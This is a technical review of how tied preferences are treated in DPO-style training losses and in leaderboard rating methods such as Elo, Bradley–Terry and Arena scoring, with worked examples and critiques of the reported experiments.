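Adding ties to ordinary DPO shrank the gaps on tied and decisive pairs by about the same proportion. The tie-aware losses shrank the gaps on tied pairs far more than those on decisive pairs, so these models learned something about which translations are close in quality. Raising β for ordinary DPO without ties also increases the ratio of decisive to tied gaps, but only to 1.3 at β = 1, where DPO-RK has 1.8 and DPO-D has 2.0.

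The models learned to predict when BLEURT would give two translations similar scores. Human translators might disagree with many of those ties. Accuracy also depended heavily on β, falling to 58.5% for DPO-RK and 62.7% for DPO-D at β = 1.

### Mathematics and a second translation test

The 2025 conference version adds GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solved 70.9% of the test problems before this training. In their conference slides, they report better results with the tie-aware losses than with ordinary DPO. They attribute the gain to "higher preservation of correctness", meaning that the models lost fewer of the correct answers they could already give.

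A decisive pair needs one correct and one incorrect solution, so a problem that the model solves eight times out of eight yields no decisive pairs. If the developer drops ties, the training data leaves out these easy problems, and training on harder ones can make the model's answers to them worse. Adding tied pairs restores these problems and keeps the model close to its starting behaviour on them. The benefit may therefore come from including the easy problems at all, rather than from the information that two solutions are equally good. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution to each problem might work just as well.

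Small gains on GSM8K also need to be confirmed with repeated runs. The benchmark has 1,319 test problems, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 points at this level of accuracy. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of up to 2.01 points between GSM8K runs with 3-billion-parameter models, the size that Chen and colleagues used. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a lead of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

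The second addition was Chinese–English translation on the ALMA-R preference data. Chen and colleagues report that the tie-aware losses did better on every metric, comparing each method's best result over five values of β from 0.1 to 0.9. That range may have disadvantaged ordinary DPO. In the 2024 Chinese–English runs, DPO needed a β of at least 1.2 to reach its best BLEURT score without overlong translations, whereas DPO-RK reached its best between 0.3 and 0.5.

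*Beyond Pairs* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B on groups of eight solutions without a tie-aware loss. It compares correct solutions with incorrect ones but never with each other. The model solved 92.4% of GSM8K test problems, more than it did with two methods that must rank every solution in a group and therefore put equally correct ones in an arbitrary order. This supports the case against giving ties a false winner, but it doesn't show that ties are worth modelling, because the method never compares tied solutions.

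### Separating TODO's loss from its ties

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. The total was fixed, so the 30% dataset had 6,000 fewer decisive pairs than the one without ties. Chen and colleagues, who worked on translation, instead kept all the decisive pairs and added ties.

The main test was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 Turbo scored the models' replies to open-ended questions out of 10:

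| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

The first row shows the effect of the loss alone. Without ties in the training data, TODO is ordinary DPO with a fixed margin of 0.5, so its leads of 0.28 for Mistral and 0.05 for Llama 3 can't come from ties.

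As the share of ties rose, TODO's lead over DPO shrank from 0.28 to 0.10 for Mistral. For Llama 3, it grew to 0.18 at a 20% share and then vanished, whereas it should keep growing if TODO makes good use of ties. Mistral's score under TODO also fell steadily, from 6.74 to 6.24, as ties replaced decisive pairs. Ties were therefore less useful for training Mistral than the pairs they replaced, though they may still have been better than no pairs at all.

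Guo and colleagues also averaged scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks that test common sense, science and general knowledge. TODO beat DPO with both models at every share of ties. Most of this lead was again present without ties, at least for Mistral, which averaged 71.0 with TODO and 66.2 with DPO. Adding ties raised TODO's best average by only 0.15 points for Mistral and 0.10 for Llama 3.

Mistral's average score under DPO was 66.2 without ties, 70.6 with 10% ties, 70.8 with 20% and 65.6 with 30%. Before preference training, it was 69.3. These swings are more likely due to unstable training runs than to the ties.

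A second set of Mistral runs, with GPT-4o as the MT-Bench grader, showed the opposite pattern. At the same threshold of 0.5, TODO's score rose from 5.73 without ties to 5.91 with 20% ties. Ordinary DPO without ties scored 5.94, so TODO's loss no longer had an advantage.

Differences of this size are probably noise. In the same set of runs, TODO without ties scored 5.85 with a threshold of 0.1, 5.44 with 0.2 and 5.73 with 0.5. Such small changes to the threshold seem unlikely to explain a drop of 0.41 followed by a rise of 0.29. The drop and the rise are both larger than any lead TODO had over DPO in the table above.

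The comparison with other methods used the scores for a threshold of 0.1. With 20% ties, TODO scored 5.96, ahead of SimPO at 5.69, KTO at 5.61 and DPO at 5.55. But DPO trained on 20,000 decisive pairs scored 5.94, practically the same as TODO. If these scores are reliable, TODO's strength is that a developer who already has ties can use them in place of a fifth of the decisive pairs without lowering the score.

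### Ties declared by people

The Chatbot Arena experiment is the most relevant to data from human judges. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral on arena votes with 17% ties and with none, then measured how often the model gave the preferred answer a higher reward.

| Method | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with 17% ties |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| SimPO | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| TODO, α = 0.1 | 76.8% | 78.5% |
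| TODO, α = 0.2 | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| TODO, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| TODO, α = 0.8 | 77.3% | 76.4% |

Human ties helped TODO at three of the four thresholds and hurt DPO. This would be expected if a tie-aware loss can use ties that ordinary DPO can't, but the differences are small. The UltraFeedback test set has 1,500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points. TODO's best result with ties is only 1 point above DPO without them.

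MT-Bench doesn't separate the methods clearly either. Adding the arena ties raised TODO's score from 5.52 to 5.83 and DPO's from 5.50 to 5.71. These tests also don't measure whether TODO recognises ties, because accuracy here means identifying the better answer.

### A simulation and a bias correction

Liu and colleagues first ran a simulation with known rewards. They drew verdicts from the Rao–Kupper model and trained the same network twice, once with the Bradley–Terry loss after breaking ties at random and once with a tie-aware loss. The tie-aware network's estimates of the reward gap were closer to the true values by an average of 0.021 at θ = 2, 0.024 at θ = 5 and 0.035 at θ = 10.

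The measured advantage of the tie-aware loss grew with θ, which agrees with their theorem on the bias from broken ties, but it grew less than the theorem suggests. For a true gap of 1, the theorem gives a Bradley–Terry error of 0.10 at θ = 2 and 0.42 at θ = 5, a fourfold increase, while the measured advantage grew by 15%. Errors in fitting the networks may have hidden much of the effect. The simulation also favoured the tie-aware loss by drawing the verdicts from the model that this loss assumes.

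Next, they tried to correct the bias in HH-RLHF, where every pair has a winner. They trained Pythia-160M, a model too small to write useful answers, using DPO with an offset based on the theorem. Test accuracy was 53.3% with ordinary DPO. With the offset, it was 55.8% at θ = 2, 60.4% at θ = 5 and 59.6% at θ = 10.

All four figures are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test sample of 240 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points, so a gain of 7 points is at most suggestive. The gain also doesn't follow from the theorem, because randomly broken ties shrink the reward gap between two answers but never reverse it, and accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher reward. If the gain is real, the offset must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how quickly a weak model learned in a single epoch.

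With the larger Pythia-2.8B and θ = 5, the corrected model beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of Llama's decisive verdicts and 53.7% of Qwen's. To be two standard errors above 50%, these rates would need to come from about 300 decisive verdicts by Llama and 730 by Qwen.

### Training on nothing but ties

In their last experiment, Liu and colleagues used the pairs that Llama or Qwen had labelled as ties. These pairs made up at most about 2% of HH-RLHF, so the team built smaller datasets with higher shares of ties and trained Pythia-2.8B on them with DPO and TDPO. To reduce bias, they used one of Llama and Qwen to label the ties and the other to judge the results.

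TDPO's win rate against DPO rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when the data contained only ties. With Llama's labels and Qwen as the judge, it was above 50% whenever ties made up more than a fifth of the data. Liu and colleagues conclude that tied samples improve the learned reward.

Training on ties alone with TDPO never changes the model, apart from numerical noise, because every reward gap starts at zero, where a tie has no effect under a tie-aware loss. Ordinary DPO does change the model on the same data.

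The judges were in effect comparing the untrained model with one that DPO had trained on nearly arbitrary labels. TDPO's win suggests that those labels made the model worse. Discarding the ties would have avoided this harm too, and would have produced the same model as TDPO. The mixed datasets have the same problem to a lesser degree, since part of TDPO's advantage there could also come from avoiding false winners.

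### Margin, regularization or information

The margin explains at least some of TODO's reported gain, because the gain appeared without any ties. It may also contribute to DPO-RK's results. At a gap of zero, DPO-RK pushes the answers in a decisive pair apart with a force of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for ordinary DPO. DPO-D also has a force of 0.5 at that point and did about as well as DPO-RK, which is evidence against a simple margin effect. But DPO-D's force fades more slowly than ordinary DPO's as the gap grows, so it still treats decisive pairs differently from ordinary DPO.

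Regularization probably accounts for much of the benefit of tie-aware losses in mathematics and some of it in translation. It is a weaker explanation for summarization, where these losses did better than ordinary DPO at a similar KL divergence. It also doesn't explain why the losses shrank gaps so much more on held-out ties than on decisive pairs.

The clearest evidence that ties carry information comes from experiments that used an ordinary loss. In the hotel experiment from *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, ties between hotels with very different irrelevant details helped more than the same number of ties between similar hotels. If ties only restrained the model, their content should have mattered much less. In a related test on a small neural network, replacing 25% of the training pairs with ties raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70% once the training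 set reached 32,000 pairs. These ties were given random winners, so developers may be able to get the information without a tie-aware loss.

Several control runs would help to separate the explanations:

- **The tie-aware loss on decisive pairs alone.** Guo and colleagues ran this, but Chen and colleagues' 2024 experiments lack it. Without it, the effect of the margin is mixed up with the effect of ties.
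- **The same decisive pairs without the ties.** At a 20% share, Guo and colleagues' dataset had 16,000 decisive pairs and 4,000 ties. They compared it with 20,000 decisive pairs, but a developer deciding whether to discard ties needs the result for the 16,000 on their own.
- **Half-wins on the same ties.** This would show whether the tie-aware formula adds anything to an ordinary loss without false winners.
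- **False ties.** The developer would flag randomly chosen decisive pairs as ties and train on those in place of the real ones. If the model did equally well, the benefit would come from regularization, since these flags say nothing true about which answers are equal.
- **A wider range of β for ordinary DPO**, continuing until its scores clearly fall. This matters most for Chinese–English translation.
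- **Repeated runs with different random seeds.** The swings in TODO's MT-Bench scores show how misleading single runs can be.

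## Scoring ties on a leaderboard

Most leaderboard operators either count a tie as half a win or leave it out, and that choice alone can determine which of two models ranks higher.

### Draws under Elo

The Elo system updates both models' ratings after every battle. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, give the formulas for model A against model B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

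new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (S − E)

E is A's expected score. S is its actual score, which is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. K is the most a single battle can change a rating.

If model A is rated 1300, model B is rated 1200, and K is 32, A's expected score is 0.64. A draw changes A's rating by 32 × (0.5 − 0.64), a loss of about 4.5 points, and B gains the same amount. A would have gained 11.5 points from a win and lost 20.5 from a defeat, so a draw changes its rating by the average of those two changes.

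Ten draws in a row would shrink the gap from 100 points to about 39. If the same draws had come first, when the ratings were still equal, they would not have changed the ratings. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the battles at once, so their order has no effect. If A has 640 wins and 360 losses against B, its lead is 100 points, and adding ten ties as half-wins lowers it to 99.

### Half-wins in a Bradley–Terry fit

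Leaderboard operators often fit Bradley–Terry with standard software for logistic regression, which accepts only wins and losses. There are three ways to enter a half-win:

- **Duplicate every battle.** A win becomes two wins, and a tie becomes one win for each side. Chatbot Arena's developers did this, according to Clayton, in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations from 19 Minutes*.
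- **Use weights.** The Arena notebook code reprinted in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) gives each win a weight of 2 and each tie a weight of 1 for both sides.
- **Write a custom fit that accepts ½ as an outcome.** Clayton's faster version does this, which avoids doubling the data.

All three methods produce the same scores. For a model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses, the first two give it 120 wins and 80 losses, and the third gives it 60 points out of 100. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case, which corresponds to a lead of 70 Elo points.

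The duplicated rows add no evidence, however, so software that treats 200 rows as 200 separate votes will report standard errors about 30% too small. Arena's notebook avoided this by resampling the original battles before converting the ties.

Clayton's code first gives every battle an outcome of ½, then overwrites that value if the battle has a recorded winner. Battles labelled "tie" or "both are bad" therefore keep the ½, but so would any battle with a missing or misspelt label. Arena's Elo code instead stopped with an error on an unexpected vote.

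### What Arena does with ties

Chiang and colleagues launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023 with an Elo leaderboard. Code quoted in a Hugging Face discussion, ehalit's *Human level representation?*, shows that "tie" and "both are bad" each counted as half a point, so a visitor who rejected both answers had the same effect on the ratings as one who liked both equally.

In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues replaced Elo with Bradley–Terry because most models don't change between battles and the full voting history was available. They said a tie would count as "half a win and half a loss". The notebook code treats "tie" and "both are bad" votes the same way, adding them together before the fit.

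The published leaderboard used the same method. In *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, eduagarcia asked why the published scores differed slightly from the notebook's. An Arena maintainer replied that the data and settings behind the scores of 29 March 2024, which covered 511,252 battles, matched the public code's, and attributed the difference to numerical error.

Arena's older code counted ties in the ratings but left them out of its win-rate charts, so a chart and the ranking could disagree about the same two models.

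Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Its current rule for ties is harder to establish. LMArena released a package, Arena-Rank, and described it as the code behind all of its leaderboards. The example in the announcement passes a public file of votes to a Bradley–Terry fit without first filtering out ties. The package itself must therefore convert or drop them, but the announcement doesn't specify which.

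Arena's *How It Works* doesn't mention ties either. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists many changes to scoring between July 2025 and October 2026, but none to the value of a tie. The half-win rule of 2023 therefore probably still applies to both buttons, though neither page confirms it. Arena also calls two models "tied" when their rank spreads overlap, which is unrelated to how it scores tied votes.

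In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor normally talks to one model, into battles between two. Since 12 May 2026, votes from these battles have counted towards the leaderboards. A visitor can skip the vote, and Arena drops the skips, so the remaining votes from direct chats include no ties.

If ordinary battles still count a tie as half a win, the leaderboard now mixes two tie rules. Suppose two equally good models each win 60% of their decisive battles against the same opponent, and 30% of votes in ordinary battles are ties. Each model then earns 57% of the points in ordinary battles. In direct chats, where visitors skip instead of declaring a tie, each earns 60%. A model with a tenth of its votes from direct chats would lead the opponent by 51 Elo points, while one with half would lead by 60.

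Arena corrects the direct-chat votes for bias towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Neither correction removes the difference in scale between the two kinds of vote. Arena also reports that direct chats contain more coding and harder prompts.

### Leaderboards without ties

Some other boards leave ties out. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings* excludes them from both its win rates and its battle counts. TTS Arena's *Ranking*, which covers text-to-speech models, describes fitting a Bradley–Terry model to wins and losses alone. The dashboard in an NVIDIA arena tool instead lists each model's wins, losses and ties beside its Elo rating, so readers can see how much of a model's record consists of ties.

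Scorio, a software library for ranking models, also ignores ties in its standard Bradley–Terry fit. It takes binary results, such as right or wrong answers, so two models tie when both succeed or both fail. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 850, both are wrong on 50, only the first is right on 60, and only the second is right on 40. The fit uses only the 100 questions on which their results differ.

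The models' accuracies are 91% and 89%. If ties are dropped, the first model wins 60% of the 100 remaining questions and leads by 70 Elo points. If each tie counts as half a win for both models, its share is 51% and its lead is 7 points. The 70-point lead correctly describes those 100 questions, but a reader could easily mistake it for a large difference in overall accuracy.

### Benchmarks scored by a model judge

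Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Its judge evaluates each pair in both orders and gives one of five verdicts, from "much better" through a tie to "much worse". When averaging, the scoring code for version 2.0, released in 2025, counts a tie as 0.5 and an ordinary win as 1, and it includes each "much better" or "much worse" verdict three times.

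Giving "much better" and "much worse" verdicts triple weight reduces the influence of ties. Suppose a model receives 20 "much better" verdicts, 20 "better", 30 ties, 20 "worse" and 10 "much worse". Counting each tie as half a win, the model scores 55% with equal weights. With triple weights, it scores 95 points out of 160, or 59.4%, and ties make up 19% of the total weight instead of 30%. If the judge reverses an ordinary verdict when the answers swap places, the two verdicts contribute a 1 and a 0, which has the same effect as two ties.

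AlpacaEval 2 doesn't let its judge declare a tie. It averages the probabilities that the judge assigns to preferring the tested model's answer, so a comparison with no preference counts as 0.5 and one with a slight preference for that answer might count as 0.55. The length-controlled score uses a regression fitted to the same probabilities to predict the result if both answers were equally long.

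Such a benchmark gives all models the same prompts and compares them with the same baseline, so differences in prompts or opponents can't make their tie rates uneven. A model whose answers resemble the baseline's can still tie more often than others.

### A reversal between two models

Suppose models X and Y each fight 100 battles against the same opponent:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 50 | 30 |
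| Ties | 20 | 55 |
| Losses | 30 | 15 |
| Win rate without ties | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Elo lead over the opponent without ties | 89 | 120 |
| Share of points with half-wins | 60% | 57.5% |
| Elo lead over the opponent with half-wins | 70 | 53 |

Y ranks higher if ties are dropped, but X ranks higher if each tie counts as half a win. Even with 10,000 battles per model, the two rules would still rank the models in opposite orders if the proportions of wins, losses and ties stayed the same.

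Leaving ties out ranks the models by the ratio of wins to losses, which is 1.67 for X and 2 for Y. This ratio measures how likely a model is to win when the visitor prefers one of the answers. Counting each tie as half a win ranks the models by the difference between wins and losses, which is 20 for X and 15 for Y. A model's share of points is 50% plus half of that difference as a percentage of all battles.

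A visitor has a 50% chance of preferring X's answer to the opponent's and a 30% chance of finding it worse. For Y, the chances are 30% and 15%. Neither model's score shows these chances separately, but somebody thinking of replacing the opponent with X or Y may care about both. Counting a tie as half a win assumes that a worse answer does as much harm as a better answer does good. If it does more than 1.33 times as much harm, Y is the better choice, even though X has more points.

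Even with a tie-aware model, the order of X and Y depends on whether the models share a tie parameter. If the operator fits a Davidson model with a separate tie parameter for each model, the leads are 89 points for X and 120 for Y, the same as when ties are dropped. With one shared tie parameter, the leads are about 115 for X and 85 for Y, because the fit matches each model's total score and the shared parameter can't account for Y tying so much more often. The operator still has to decide whether Y's extra ties are evidence about its strength or only reflect how often it ties.

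### Giving "both are bad" a different value

The order of X and Y can change again if "both are bad" is scored differently from a tie. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a dataset built from 128,287 comparisons, codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and either a loss or "both are bad" as 0.

Suppose visitors chose "both are bad" in 15 of X's 20 ties but only 5 of Y's 55. If neither model gets points for those votes, X has 52.5 points and Y has 55, so Y leads. This scoring accounts for how often a model's answers are unacceptable, but it also penalises a model that happens to receive more prompts that no model can answer well.

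In a Bradley–Terry fit, a score of 0 for one model means a win for the other. Fitting directly to scores that code "both are bad" as 0 would therefore count each of those votes as a win for the model listed second in the pair.

Participants in ehalit's discussion suggested another approach, which counts a "both are bad" vote as a loss for both models to an imaginary perfect AI. Under Elo, the perfect AI's rating would keep rising, and each further loss would lower the real models' ratings by less. Under Bradley–Terry, an opponent that never loses has no finite score. As its score grows without limit, its battles stop affecting the other models' scores, so the result is the same as discarding the "both are bad" votes.

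The imaginary opponent can have a finite score only if it sometimes loses. An operator could count each "tie" vote as a loss for it, assuming the visitor found both answers good. The opponent would then represent an acceptable answer instead of a perfect one.

### When different tie rates change the ranking

Because half-wins pull a model's share of points towards 50%, its lead depends on how often it ties. These are the figures for a model that wins 64% of its decisive battles:

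| Tie rate | Share of points | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.0% | 100 |
| 20% | 61.2% | 79 |
| 40% | 58.4% | 59 |
| 60% | 55.6% | 39 |

If all models' leads shrink by the same proportion, the order stays the same, but it can change when some models have more ties than others for reasons unrelated to their strength.

One such reason is the mix of prompts. Suppose 60% of votes on easy prompts and 10% on hard prompts are ties. Model P wins 65% of its decisive battles and model Q wins 68%, on both kinds of prompt. If 20% of P's prompts and 70% of Q's are easy, their overall tie rates are 20% and 45%. If each tie counts as half a win, P leads an average opponent by 85 points and Q by 70. If ties are dropped, P's lead is 108 points and Q's is 131.

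Leaving ties out doesn't always solve the problem. It works in this example because each model's decisive win rate is the same on easy and hard prompts. Suppose another model receives equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, and wins 40% of its decisive battles on the easy ones and 70% on the hard ones. Hard prompts make up 69% of the battles left after ties are removed, so the model's win rate is 60.8%, compared with 55% if both kinds of prompt had equal weight. An operator who wants a ranking for a particular mix of prompts has to weight the battles to match that mix.

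A model's score can also depend mainly on a few opponents, and on how often it ties with them, because some pairs of models on Chatbot Arena have many more battles than others. In a table from Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo had 3,053 battles against Claude 2.1 and 144 against Mistral 7B.

In the next example, model P has battles only against a weak model W. Model Q has battles only against a strong model S, whose lead over W comes from separate battles. The gaps are in Elo points:

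| Comparison | Tie rate | Gap without ties | Gap with half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| P over W | 10% | 174 | 154 |
| S over W | 30% | 174 | 117 |
| Q over S | 40% | 52 | 31 |
| Q over W, by adding the last two gaps | – | 226 | 148 |

Q is 52 points ahead of P when ties are dropped, but P is 6 points ahead when they count as half-wins, because both comparisons that connect Q to W have high tie rates. A direct comparison between P and Q would give evidence about their order that doesn't depend on these other pairs.

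Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to pairs that appear often, so that frequently compared models don't dominate the fit. Chiang and colleagues described a similar weighting in their 2024 paper. The weighting makes the ranking depend less on how often each pair is compared, but it doesn't change the share of ties within a pair. In the example above, the weights would have no effect, because the comparisons form no closed loop and the fit reproduces every gap exactly.

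### Re-analyses of arena votes

Published comparisons show that the tie rule matters in real data, though less than in these examples. Tang and colleagues replayed the votes in their three arena datasets in chronological order and predicted each result, ties included, from the ratings at that point. They ran each rating system twice, once updating the ratings after draws and once leaving them unchanged. On VisionArena, ignoring draws raised Elo's accuracy from 42.8% to 45.1%, and that of an online version of Bradley–Terry from 47.0% to 47.5%.

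Tang and colleagues suggest that Elo may have gained more because it doesn't model uncertainty. Their results are for ratings that change after each vote, so they may not fully apply to Arena, which now fits all the votes together. The paper also reports only accuracy, which can improve without changing the models' ranking.

Daynauth and colleagues compared Elo and Bradley–Terry rankings on 244,978 Chatbot Arena battles between 57 models, some with fewer than 1,000 battles and others with more than 30,000. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. Tie handling may have contributed to the difference, because the paper scores a tie as 0.5 in general but writes the Bradley–Terry formula in terms of wins only. The two methods also use the votes differently, so the difference can't be attributed to ties alone.

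A cleaner test would fit the same Bradley–Terry model to the same battles under each tie rule and list the models that change places.

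## Testing whether leaderboard ties mean equal ability

Counting a tie as half a win moves two models' ratings closer together. This makes sense if a tie is evidence that the models are close in ability, but the voter only compared two answers to one prompt. A strong model and a weak one will both name Paris as the capital of France, so a tie on that prompt is poor evidence about how they compare on harder ones.

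### Predicting battles with and without ties

Tang and colleagues tested the assumption that ties mean equal ability by predicting each battle in LMArena, SearchArena and VisionArena from the models' ratings at that point, with and without rating updates after ties. If ties are good evidence that two models are close in ability, ignoring them should make the predictions worse.

They used four rating systems. Two were Elo and an online version of Bradley–Terry. Glicko-2 resembles Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is, as does TrueSkill, which was designed for matching players on Xbox Live. These are the accuracies on SearchArena:

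| Rating system | All battles update ratings | Random battles skipped | Ties skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.94% | 43.77% | 45.03% |
| Bradley–Terry | 46.28% | 46.23% | 47.29% |
| Glicko-2 | 46.95% | 46.93% | 47.91% |
| TrueSkill | 46.86% | 46.85% | 46.90% |

Across the three datasets, skipping ties raised accuracy by an average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. These gains are relative, so a 1% gain on an accuracy of 47% is about half a percentage point. Skipping the same number of battles at random made almost no difference, so the gains don't come from making fewer updates.

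Skipping ties improves predictions only slightly. For Bradley–Terry on SearchArena, it corrected about 230 of 22,800 predictions. Tang and colleagues found statistically significant gains in 18 of 23 comparisons, but their test treats battles as independent. One change in a rating affects many later predictions, so the test probably overstates the evidence.

Accuracy also depends on when the system predicts a tie. For every system except TrueSkill, Tang and colleagues predicted a tie if the two models' expected scores differed by less than a set margin. They tried margins from 0.05, which covers models up to 17 Elo points apart, to 0.45, which covers models up to 168 points apart. They chose the margin that worked best on the first 5% of battles, before the ratings had much time to separate.

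The choice of margin probably doesn't explain the result. Tang and colleagues picked the margin that worked best with tie updates, which should favour the run that included them. When they varied the margin, skipping ties gave a better trade-off between accuracy on ties and accuracy on decisive battles. Skipping ties also raised accuracy on decisive battles alone by a median of 0.7%, and that measure depends only on which model has the higher rating, not on the margin.

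### Ratings that move too much

The gains could also come from the size of the rating updates. Suppose 35% of battles between two closely matched models are ties. Under a constant tie rate or the Davidson model, counting ties as half-wins shrinks the rating gap to about 65% of its size. Random fluctuations in the ratings also shrink, because a tie moves the ratings less than a win does, but only to about 81% of their size. The fluctuations are larger relative to the gap, so the weaker model is ahead more often.

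Skipping ties corrects this, but so would lowering K, Elo's maximum change per battle, by 35%. Skipping random battles does not, because it changes neither the long-run gap nor the fluctuations. This would explain why Elo gained most, while Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, which make smaller changes as a rating's uncertainty falls, gained least. Tang and colleagues describe tuning the tie margin but not K.

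Skipping ties could therefore improve online ratings even if ties are more common between closely matched models, as Davidson's model assumes. It may not help a leaderboard that fits all its votes together. If such a leaderboard has only two models, counting ties as half-wins and discarding them always put the same model first, because both rules favour the model with more wins than losses.

### Easy prompts and close ratings

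Tang and colleagues also looked at which battles end in ties. GPT-4.1 rated the prompts from 3,000 LMArena battles for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty (risk ratio 1.37) and 35% more likely on prompts rated 0 for subjectivity (risk ratio 1.35). If the usual tie rate is 35%, about 48% of battles on the easiest prompts end in ties, so roughly half still have a winner.

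The other difficulty ratings made no clear difference. The most subjective prompts had fewer ties, perhaps because people react more strongly to creative writing. But all the labels came from one model, and voters may disagree with it about which prompts are easy. The tie rates suggest that the datasets count "both are bad" as a tie. If so, prompts too hard for both competing models would also produce ties, which could hide a fall in ordinary ties as prompts get harder.

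Closeness of rating hardly predicted ties at all. The risk ratio stayed near 1 except in the tenth of battles with the widest rating differences, where it was between 0.89 and 0.96. But even a model in which ties depend only on closeness predicts little change over a narrow range. If equally strong models tie 35% of the time, the predicted tie rates are:

| Rating difference (Elo points) | Davidson | Rao–Kupper |
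|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 50 | 34.8% | 34.4% |
| 100 | 34.1% | 32.6% |
| 200 | 31.5% | 26.4% |
| 300 | 27.8% | 19.1% |

A tenth of the LMArena data is about 10,600 battles, so the tie rate in each tenth has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. Davidson's model predicts a drop of 0.9 percentage points at a rating difference of 100, which would be hard to detect. At a difference of 200, its predicted tie rate is 90% of the rate for equal models, within the range that Tang and colleagues found for the widest differences. Their nearly flat curve is therefore compatible with Davidson's model if few battles involve differences above 200. The curve fits the Rao–Kupper model less well, unless the range of ratings was very narrow.

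Data with a wider range of abilities does show a link between ties and similar ability. In the Chatbot Arena votes that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* analysed, the median tie rate was nearly twice as high for evenly matched pairs as for all pairs.

Even if this link is real, ties may add little to what the wins and losses already show. In the two-step form of Davidson's model from Arnaudo and colleagues, one step decides whether there is a winner. If equal models tie 35% of the time, that step adds only about 3% to the statistical information about a 100-point Elo gap, and about 12% for a 200-point gap. The tie rate also can't show which model is better, because it is the same whichever one leads.

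### Letting each pair have its own tie rate

Ameli and colleagues keep ties but don't assume that the tie rate depends only on how close two language models' scores are. The standard Rao–Kupper and Davidson models have a single tie parameter, so they predict the same tie rate for any two pairs with the same score gap. The 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed didn't fit this pattern well.

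A separate parameter for each of the 3,455 pairs of models in the data would risk fitting noise. Ameli and colleagues instead build each pair's parameter from numbers that belong to the two models:

log ν_ij = g_i · φ_j + g_j · φ_i

Here g_i is a list of numbers fitted for model i, one per factor, and φ_i is a list of the same length fixed in advance. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With one factor, if model A has g = 0.5 and φ = 1 and model B has g = 0.2 and φ = 0.8, then log ν = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Under Rao–Kupper, A and B would then tie 29% of the time if they were equally strong.

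The two contributions are added, so a model that often ties can raise a pair's tie rate even if its opponent rarely ties. The fixed numbers come from cosine waves that run along the list of models, so the fitted numbers have no simple meaning. The fitted numbers can be used to describe which pairs tie often, but not to explain why they do.

Ameli and colleagues fitted these models to all the data, then refitted them on 90% and tested them on the other 10%. According to Bakshi and colleagues, this test holds out whole pairs of language models. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in the predicted number of ties per pair, with more weight on pairs with more battles. They can be compared within a column but not between columns.

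| Model | Numbers fitted for ties | Error on fitted data | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, one tie parameter | 1 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| Rao–Kupper, 10 factors | 1,290 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| Rao–Kupper, 20 factors | 2,580 | 16.8 | 66.4 |
| Davidson, one tie parameter | 1 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| Davidson, 1 factor | 129 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
| Davidson, 10 factors | 1,290 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| Davidson, 20 factors | 2,580 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

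Ten factors cut the held-out error for ties by more than half. Twenty factors fitted the original data even better but did about as badly as a single parameter on held-out data, a clear sign of overfitting. With ten factors, Rao–Kupper's held-out error also fell for wins, from 54.5 to 26.3, but rose for losses, from 29.1 to 38.6.

Ameli and colleagues also report that their method reduced errors in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude. These errors measure how closely the method reproduces each chatbot's overall tie rate in the data used to fit it. A model with at least 129 adjustable parameters can easily match 129 overall tie rates. The average log loss fell much less, from 1.0095 to 1.0055 for the Rao–Kupper model with ten factors.

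The rankings barely changed across the 30 versions of their models that Ameli and colleagues compared. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. In every comparison, τ was at least 0.96. Two rankings with a τ of 0.96 order 2% of pairs differently, or about 165 of the 8,256 pairs of chatbots. The top places were stable, and most changes were lower down. Allowing for correlations between chatbots' performances changed the rankings more than the treatment of ties did.

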